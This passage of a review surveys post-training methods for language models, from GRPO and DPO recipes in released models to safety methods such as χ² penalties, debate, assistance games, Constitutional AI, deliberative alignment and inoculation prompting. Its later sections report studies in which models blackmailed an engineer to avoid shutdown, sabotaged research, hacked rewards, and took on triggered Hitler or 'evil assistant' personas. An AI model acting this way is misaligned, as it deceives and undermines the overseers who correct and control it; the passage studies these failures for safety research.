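Shah and colleagues recommend putting K1 in the reward by default. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the KL penalty in the reward under standard GRPO, and training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried. The two results are compatible because Shah and colleagues used RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which, unlike standard GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

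That division changes the penalty's effect. If all eight answers to a question are right, GRPO normally gives each an advantage of zero. With the penalty in the reward, the eight totals differ slightly, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns those differences into advantages of ordinary size. This happens however small $\beta$ is, so a penalty that should be weak determines the whole update for that question. Yao and colleagues prove more generally that, under GRPO's normalisation, merging the reward and penalty changes the objective.

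Their solution, FRPO, normalises the task rewards first and subtracts the penalty afterwards. For token $t$ of response $i$ the advantage is

$$\hat A_i-\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,j}\mid x,y_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,j}\mid x,y_{i,<j})}$$

The sum adds up K1 from the current token to the end, so it includes the effect on later tokens. Yao and colleagues compared FRPO against training with the usual penalty in the loss and against training with no penalty. Shah and colleagues left out the no-penalty comparison in their main tests. The table shows Yao and colleagues' average scores over six mathematics benchmarks, where each score is the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

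| Model | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO had a higher average score than training without a penalty at every model size, which is the best evidence so far that a correctly derived penalty can be worth using. Its advantage over the usual penalty is less consistent: it scored higher on all six benchmarks with the 30B model, but lower on four of the six with the 4B model. The published margins of error come from resampling each model's answers, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs. The usual penalty also raised the 4B model's average by 9 points and lowered the 30B model's by nearly 3, a reversal the derivation doesn't predict.

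## What developers of released models chose

Developers who release a model have to settle on one training recipe, which usually costs far more to run than a research experiment. Technical reports on open models describe these recipes and sometimes explain why developers chose them. This evidence is observational, since developers rarely retrain the same model with another method for comparison.

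### How DPO spread

In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open tools, and most models that people called aligned had only had supervised fine-tuning. Zephyr-β came out in October, once people had found workable data and learning rates. Tülu 2 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) followed, and many other developers then adopted DPO, although its loss hadn't changed since May.

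A similar offline loss, SLiC-HF, came out before DPO but was never widely adopted. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert attributes this to both luck and effectiveness, and thinks DPO's biggest effect was to let more people experiment with fine-tuning. The derivation helped make that possible, because the normaliser cancels and DPO therefore needs neither a reward model nor sampling during training. In this case, the algebra produced a method that needs less compute as well as a justification for it.

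### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two changes Meta made to DPO for Llama 3. The first was to leave formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, out of the loss. These tokens occur in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once, and Meta found that this could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. A marker at the very start of both responses would cancel out of the loss because it follows the same prompt in each, but the end marker doesn't cancel because the text before it differs. DPO's derivation uses the probability of the whole response, including the end marker, so leaving that token out is a heuristic.

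Meta's second change was to add a supervised loss on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2. Meta wanted to preserve formatting and to stop preferred responses from becoming less likely, a problem called likelihood displacement. It published this fix in July 2024, about three months before Razin and colleagues explained the mechanism behind the problem. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computing and performed better.

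Ai2 published more of its comparison in *Tulu 3* (2024), which gives the average benchmark scores of models trained from one early checkpoint on the same preference dataset.

| Method | Settings tried | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

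Only length-normalised DPO scored higher than the starting checkpoint, so Ai2 tuned it further and used it in the final models. But Ai2 tried six runs of length-normalised DPO and only one of ordinary DPO. The best run also made one pass through the data, while the ordinary DPO run made three. Among the length-normalised runs with the same number of passes and learning rate as ordinary DPO, the best scored 55.7, only half a point higher than ordinary DPO. Reducing the passes from three to one, with everything else fixed, raised the score by 3.9 points.

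The penalty strength also differed. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, so on a 500-token response its $\beta$ of 5 acts like a $\beta$ of 0.01 in ordinary DPO. Ai2 ran ordinary DPO only at 0.1. The comparison was a sensible way to choose a recipe on a budget, but it's weak evidence that dividing by length caused the improvement.

The best settings also depended on the data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ was best on one mixture of preference data and $2\times10^{-7}$ on another. Using the first rate on the second mixture would have lowered the score by 3.2 points, twice the gain that put length-normalised DPO first.

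Ai2 later compared DPO with PPO again. PPO scored slightly lower and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledged that more work might have improved PPO. They used DPO for preferences because it needed less compute, and kept PPO mainly for tasks with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. For these tasks, they added their own heuristic, a reward of −10 for any response the model didn't finish.

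### Reinforcement learning recipes in 2025

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, focused attention on reinforcement learning on checkable problems and on GRPO, the algorithm it used. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, traces the choice of GRPO to DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics, where DeepSeek removed PPO's second network to make training cheaper.

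Two other Chinese companies soon replaced GRPO's clipping. MiniMax used CISPO for MiniMax-M1 in June because clipping kept discarding rare words such as "however" and "wait", where a model often rechecks its reasoning. Alibaba had trained the original Qwen3 models with GRPO but switched to GSPO for updated versions in July. It did so for stability as well as for the argument from principle for whole-response ratios. Verma credits GSPO with stopping the collapses that token-level ratios cause in mixture-of-experts models.

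Developers also borrowed from one another. *MiMo* (2025), the report on a model from Xiaomi, describes its algorithm as GRPO with recent improvements from other researchers, including DAPO's practice of skipping questions that the model always or never gets right. Xiaomi made its own additions to address problems in training. Programming tasks gave too few rewards, so Xiaomi made the reward depend on the difficulty of the tests a program passed. As the model improved, skipping easy questions left too little to train on, so Xiaomi reused some of them.

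*Olmo 3* (2025), also from Ai2, explains in unusual detail where each part of its recipe came from. For its reasoning model, Ai2 found that further supervised training on answers from the larger Qwen3 32B made the model worse. The same answers helped when Ai2 used them as the preferred answers in DPO pairs, with answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. Ai2 labeled the larger model's answer as preferred in every pair, without judging the pairs individually.

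Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had warned about one-sided preferences like these, because the DPO optimum then ignores the KL penalty. Ai2 kept DPO and managed the risk by stopping early, making only one pass through the data and tuning the dataset's size. IPO's derivation had revealed a real danger, but developers could avoid it without adopting IPO.

Ai2 then trained Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning, making seven changes to GRPO. Two follow the algebra of the policy gradient. Ai2 stopped dividing by the standard deviation, citing the bias towards very easy and very hard questions, and averaged over tokens to avoid a length bias. A third corrects for the mismatch between the generating and training programs by multiplying each token's loss by the ratio of the probabilities the two programs give it, up to a cap. Two more remove questions that provide no gradient and refill the batch. The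 last two loosen restrictions on the policy by raising the upper clipping limit and dropping the KL penalty.

Ai2 says it dropped the penalty because other developers commonly do so, and because dropping it allows freer updates and didn't destabilise training. In a footnote, Ai2 adds that some further changes, including one for overlong responses, brought no consistent improvement.

### Open models of 2026

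Two months after the Olmo 3 report, the Chinese company Z.ai published *GLM-5* (2026), whose loss, unlike Olmo 3's, still divides by both GRPO's standard deviation and the response length. Z.ai dropped the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Like Ai2, it corrected for mismatches between the training and generating programs, but it used a different rule. Z.ai ignores a token if the training program's probability for it is more than twice or less than half the generating program's. For example, if the generating program gives a token a probability of 3% and the training program gives it 1%, Z.ai ignores the token, while Olmo 3's one-sided cap keeps it with a weight of one third.

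GLM-5's recipe also includes clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28, the values DAPO made popular. Z.ai says it trained entirely on-policy in this stage, so the clipping has no effect if that means one update per batch.

The stability of GLM-5's reinforcement learning depended on a software component that does not appear in any loss function. The model reads long texts by selecting the 2,048 earlier tokens most relevant to the current one. Fast versions of this selection sometimes gave different results for the same input, and reinforcement learning then deteriorated drastically within a few steps. Z.ai solved the problem with a slower version that always gives the same result.

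Both GLM-5 and DeepSeek's next major model finish with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities that teacher models assign to its tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists with GRPO, at settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models, and then combining more than ten of them by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

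where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's reason is that mixed training and averaging the specialists' parameters often cost some of their abilities. Z.ai's is similar, since each of its training stages tended to erode skills learned in earlier ones.

The two companies estimate the divergence differently. Z.ai uses only the sampled token, with the log-ratio of teacher to student as the advantage. DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because it found the single-token estimate noisy and often unstable. Leaving aside clipping and software mismatch, both methods give the same average gradient at each position, so bias gives no theoretical reason to prefer either one. The choice depends on noise and on whether a developer can build the software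 to compute the full divergence.

The method needs to match prompts to teachers, but the formula leaves this out. If every teacher graded every response, the best student would be a weighted geometric average of the teachers. With two equally weighted teachers, one giving the right answer 99% of the time and the other choosing evenly between the right answer and one wrong one, the student would be right 91% of the time. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the student learns selectively from the relevant specialist, but that depends on the matching.

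DeepSeek used a mathematical argument to design its infrastructure. Its cluster can interrupt a response at any time, and the simplest fix is to restart the response. *DeepSeek-V4* calls this mathematically incorrect because short responses are more likely to finish without interruption. If each 1,000 tokens carried a 5% risk of interruption, a 1,000-token response would finish 95% of the time and a 20,000-token response only 36% of the time, so the training data would contain too many short responses. DeepSeek instead saves each token as the model writes it and resumes from the last saved token. Restarting violates the policy gradient's assumption that responses come from the policy, and a developer who didn't consider that assumption could easily miss the error.

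Smaller developers' reports also stress practical concerns. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) justifies its reinforcement learning method by its stability and efficient use of computing. *Limite 1B* (November 2026) describes a model trained with distillation, DPO and then DPPO, which limits updates to a trust region of fixed radius. In the first run, a high learning rate and about 19 updates per batch of responses produced quick gains, but the policy drifted and the reward eventually collapsed. The trust region was meant to control drift, but the developers still had to choose a stopping point by looking at the results, and they kept the checkpoint from update 213, before the collapse.

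All the recipes in the table below combine derived and heuristic parts, so they belong to the same grade, derived with added heuristic parts.

| Model | Report | Method | Derived parts | Heuristic additions | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | DPO | DPO loss | masked formatting tokens, supervised loss | stability, less computing than PPO |
| Tülu 3 | Nov 2024 | length-normalised DPO, then PPO | DPO loss, policy gradient | division by length, clip, penalty for unfinished responses | best score in a small comparison, lower cost |
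| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | GRPO | policy gradient, group baseline | clip, two divisions | no second network |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | CISPO | policy gradient, importance ratio | cap on the ratio | keeps rare but useful tokens |
| Qwen3 updates | July 2025 | GSPO | ratio for the whole response | root of the ratio, clip | stability |
| Olmo 3 | Dec 2025 | DPO, then modified GRPO | DPO loss, advantages without division | pairs labelled by model size, raised clip, cap on mismatch | less bias, common practice |
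| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | GRPO, then distillation | policy gradient, KL to teachers | two divisions, clip, mismatch filter | faster improvement, recovery of lost skills |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | GRPO, then distillation | policy gradient, exact KL to teachers | teacher weights, matching of prompts to teachers | combining specialists without losing skills |
| Limite 1B | Nov 2026 | DPO, then DPPO | DPO loss, trust region | cap on the ratio, chosen stopping point | rapid gains |

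### What adoption can show

A released model is good evidence that its recipe can work at that scale, with that data and that team, but it doesn't establish that another recipe would have done worse. These models also can't be used to judge whether derived methods beat heuristic ones, because no developer used a purely derived or purely heuristic method. The developers of Olmo 3 and GLM-5 made opposite choices about dividing by the standard deviation, and both models turned out capable. That fits Khatri and colleagues' finding that the division made little difference to accuracy on mathematics, but the two models differ in so many other ways that the comparison adds little.

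Developers often don't choose independently, so several of them making the same choice is weaker evidence than it would be if they did. Ai2 cites other developers' practice to support dropping the KL penalty, and one of the reports it cites is on GLM-4.5, GLM-5's predecessor. Researchers also copy developers. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a study of how self-training fails, used GRPO because it was the most widely deployed method of its kind. Each new user makes a method look better established, and popular methods also get better software and better-known settings, which makes them easier to choose again.

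Developers mostly don't report the methods they rejected. Verma calls the published literature on this kind of training the small fraction of runs that worked. Llama 3's PPO trial, Tülu 3's table and Olmo 3's footnote are useful exceptions, but even there the developers don't report how much effort they put into each alternative. The leading closed laboratories disclose still less about their current training methods, although Anthropic published an early one, Constitutional AI. The table therefore contains little information about how developers trained the strongest models.

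Lambert, who has experience building such models as first author of the Tülu 3 report, reads the controlled studies as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning. Developers still use DPO, in Lambert's account, because it is simple and lets them test new data quickly. Recent models trained with DPO include SmolLM 3; NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which combines it with a second offline loss; and Liquid AI's LFM2, which uses the length-normalised version.

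Lambert hypothesizes that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one. It may help most in recipes like Olmo 3's, which mix training data from many teacher models, and less in cleaner ones. On this view, most large laboratories have enough engineers to use methods that can produce stronger models. GLM-5 fits this view, since Z.ai went straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, even for conversational style. But laboratories with the resources for reinforcement learning can also use more data and train larger models, so the strength of their models can't show how much the choice of method contributed.

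## Derived and heuristic methods for safety goals

Developers chose most of these recipes for their cost, their stability and their scores on chat and mathematics. Those scores are poor measures of honesty, of good behaviour in situations unlike the training data, and of resistance to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In mathematics, a program can check the answer, so the reward nearly matches the goal. Nobody can write such a program for honesty, so developers have to train on a stand-in, and a rising score on it can be a sign of reward hacking. Ordinary scores can also miss damage. For example, GRPO made models badly overconfident without making them less accurate.

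Methods for these goals therefore need their own evidence. Researchers have derived some of these methods from mathematical models of reward errors, arguments and cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have also described several heuristic methods that they use to train their own models, each based on a plain-language idea about what a model learns from its training data.

### Reward errors and the KL penalty

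In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into the true value of a response and an error, $U=V+X$. They found that whether the KL penalty can stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model depends on how common extreme errors are. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the chance of a value above $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, while in a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly.

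Suppose rewards are heavy-tailed, with a $1/t^3$ chance of exceeding $t$. A policy that raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 to 1% gains about 15 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that raises the chance of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 points would require a KL divergence of at least 112.

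When rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn any average reward with almost no penalty. If the extreme rewards are errors, its responses may be no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

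They then examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. Its scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also failed to find the predicted exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

Reward hacking still happens. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which true quality fell as a policy kept optimising, and suggest that error and value aren't independent. For example, if a reward model makes large errors only on middling responses, those responses can get the highest scores even if the errors are light-tailed and average to zero. The penalty seems to fail in current models in a different way from the one the theorem describes.

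The practical worry behind the theorem has held up better. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested it by training Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, both without a KL penalty and with penalties of four different strengths. According to a much larger judge, all the policies hacked the reward in similar ways.

Another common defence is to combine several reward models. Developers already used this heuristic widely when *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derived a proof that it reduces reward hacking. The shortfall compared with training on the ideal reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of models, so quadrupling the number of models halves the shortfall.

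### A χ² penalty against reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a definition of reward hacking to derive a different penalty. They assume that the proxy reward used in training has correlation $r$ with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

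The argument is short. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with it. This error averages zero under the base policy. Under any other policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, the same one that the offline method χPO penalises. Rearranging gives

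$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where each $\Delta$ is a gain over the base policy. With $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and $\chi^2=1$, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain required $\chi^2=4$, the bound would be −0.25, which guarantees nothing. A policy that maximises the right-hand side, and gets it above zero, can't be hacking the reward.

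The definition doesn't determine a single penalty, though. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same correlation and optimises against the worst true reward consistent with it. Its penalty excludes the part of the policy's movement that the proxy gain accounts for. In the first example, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8.

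Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for penalising differences from the base policy in how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, rather than only in which actions it chooses. For example, a policy that gives a simulated diabetes patient slightly too little insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient ends up with dangerous glucose levels.

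The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, situations and actions | χ², situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
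| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Small gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse seen with no penalty. For the chatbot, χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is within the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.27). In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from comparing situations as well as actions, and the choice of divergence mattered little. Including situations makes no difference for a chatbot that writes one response, because the two comparisons are then equivalent, but it could matter for agents that work over many steps.

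The chatbot test also has two limitations. First, the "true" reward came from a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy could also hack. Second, a developer who can't observe the true reward can't use it to choose the best penalty strength. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but using it requires knowing $r$.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise answers that people can't judge unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person decides which one won, and the decision becomes the training reward.

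The case for debate comes from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads a single written proof can verify answers to problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. Debate extends the judge's reach by repeatedly halving the dispute. Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a million-step calculation. The debater states the calculation's halfway result, and the opponent picks the half they think contains a mistake. They then repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, and a person can check it.

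This assumes that the honest debater can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it can't. Take a number that is the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so both know that one of the claims about the ranges is false. But to find out which one, they would have to factorise the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Such arguments also arose in early experiments.

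In prover-estimator debate, the honest side no longer has to find the false claim. The prover breaks the argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% probability of being true. The prover can't reliably find a claim whose probability is badly wrong, so it gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument.

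Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can avoid losing to it. What counts as comparable depends on the number of claims $q$ at each step, because the computation required in the proof includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover also needs a stable argument, meaning that if each claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, at least a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong before the majority changes, which gives $\rho=4$. Correct arguments that depend on a delicate combination of claims fail this condition, so a prover who relies on one can lose. Even a stable argument with $d$ levels guarantees a reward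 of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/4,096 for $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, and the noise in real training could hide a reward that small.

An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found and fixed the error. The corrected theorem still covers only part of the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater can disclose harmful information while arguing.

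Experiments have tested simpler forms of debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that early researchers found short debates might not be enough to make judges more accurate if the judges couldn't read the whole source text. Later researchers gave the text only to the debaters. Judges then made better judgements after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges.

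*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models. Debate helped the people, but its effect on AI judges varied. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% ($p=0.044$) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0% ($p=0.068$). With more than 40 experiments, a couple of results below $p=0.05$ would be likely by chance alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about weak judges.

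Most of this work measures whether a debate helps a judge reach the right answer, but the theorems are about what a model learns when debate supplies its reward throughout training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make recommendations for experiments with this kind of training but report no results.

### Assistance games

RLHF rewards responses that people approve of, so a model can gain by misleading them. An assistance game removes this incentive by changing the objective. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on the person's goal $\theta$, which the assistant can't see. The assistant chooses its actions from the history so far, to maximise

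$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}R(s_t,a_t^{H},a_t^{R};\theta)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Deceiving the person earns nothing here, since the reward depends on the real goal. Watching the person or asking a question can pay off, because it reveals something about $\theta$.

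The assistance-game objective is hard to optimise. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a version of Minecraft where the person can see the plan of a house and the assistant can't. There were about $10^{400}$ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. An assistant trained using PPO alongside a simulated person built essentially none of the house. With several adjustments, it built 7%. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. This is no longer an assistance game, and the researchers warn that it could encourage the assistant to stop the person from acting.

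The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends the game-playing system AlphaZero. It predicts the person's goal and next action, then uses those predictions to plan ahead. It built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the simulated person took from 200 to 158. It improved on PPO by pursuing the same objective in a better way, and parts of it are heuristic. Its loss is a weighted sum of five terms, one of which was added to keep the goal predictions from overfitting to recent houses.

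In one study, human participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning and 4.0 for a human expert. The fine-tuned assistant was a weak baseline because it had only nine recorded sessions with an expert assistant to imitate, though Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings for it. They didn't compare against RLHF, which they considered hard to apply because people can't easily judge a single movement in isolation.

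The main safety argument for the approach is that the assistant would be less inclined to deceive, but the study measured help with building and didn't test this. Moving to language models will also weaken the argument. In Minecraft, a program can calculate exactly how far the building is from the plan. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a second model could judge whether the assistant completed the task, but the assistant might learn to exploit that model's errors.

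The closest test with language models uses a related objective. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to increase the user's ability to bring about changes. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. In theoretical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated interactions.

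### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace many human judgements of harmlessness with a written list of principles. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes its two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests, criticises its answers according to a principle, and rewrites them. Developers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the fine-tuned model produces pairs of responses, another model picks the better of each pair according to a randomly chosen principle, and these choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The second stage uses the derived losses of RLHF, but the idea that a model can turn general principles into good training data is heuristic.

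*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the approach makes models less helpful, and that training on its synthetic data can make smaller models collapse, as happened with Llama 3-8B. *Living constitutions* (2026) adds that the feedback can only be as good as the model that gives it.

Anthropic still relies on a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as crucial to training. The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that, in a fictional scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a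 crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, in larger quantity | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice dataset was the least like the test and the most efficient. It also gave the best result on a broader automated audit. The most important step in producing the dataset was having Claude rewrite each response to fit the constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

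These experiments test components of a heuristic method, but Kutasov and colleagues had an explanation to guide them. They suspected that where safety training was thin, the model fell back on the way AIs behave in fiction. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, which supported this explanation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

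The same research shows how a safety score can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their evaluations don't cover. They also don't expect these methods to prevent reward hacking when the training environment encourages it.

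### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to train a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, gives it the relevant rules along with each request, and records its reasoning and answer. OpenAI then keeps the good examples, removes the rules from their prompts, and fine-tunes the model on these examples so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the rules.

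In the original form of Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training data, but the model being trained never learns their text. OpenAI presents this as the main difference from its own method. Anthropic has since narrowed the difference by training models on documents about its constitution.

OpenAI reports that o1, its first model trained this way, resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless requests. It also says that the training carried over to unfamiliar situations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because o1 reasoned at length before answering and the others did not. A fairer comparison would train two copies of one reasoning model on the same safety examples, but mention the rules in the examples' reasoning for only one copy.

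Later work found weaknesses. *RAPO* (2026) argues that safe reasoning tends to fail when a request is complex and the model devotes little of a long chain of reasoning to safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies weaker models that learn from the reasoning of stronger ones, and traces the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the base model.

### Inoculation prompting

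Inoculation prompting is used when the training data contain an unwanted behaviour. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removes the instruction after training. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction, so it is less likely to adopt it in general.

Inoculation prompting addresses emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, have gone on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained with an instruction that elicits the bad behaviour rarely misbehaved under ordinary prompts. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper with the same main title, sketch a theory of why this works. Suppose a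 flawed reward favours cheating 90% of the time. It teaches much more to a model that cheats 5% of the time than to one that already cheats 80% of the time because of an instruction. The theory therefore predicts that instructions which produce more of the behaviour before training should protect better. The experiments supported this prediction, so developers can screen instructions before training on them.

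Finding a strong enough instruction isn't always possible. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation prompts failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the untrained model refused. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

A more serious problem is that inoculation may only hide the behaviour. Tan and colleagues noticed that prompts such as "You write insecure code" could bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that harmless prompts could too. Models they had inoculated against misalignment from insecure code misbehaved when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model.

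In another experiment, they used data that teach a model to identify as Hitler when a question has a certain format. The models did so 31% of the time without inoculation, while with it, seven of ten did so at most 1% of the time. But when Dubiński and colleagues put the inoculation prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often triggered the persona.

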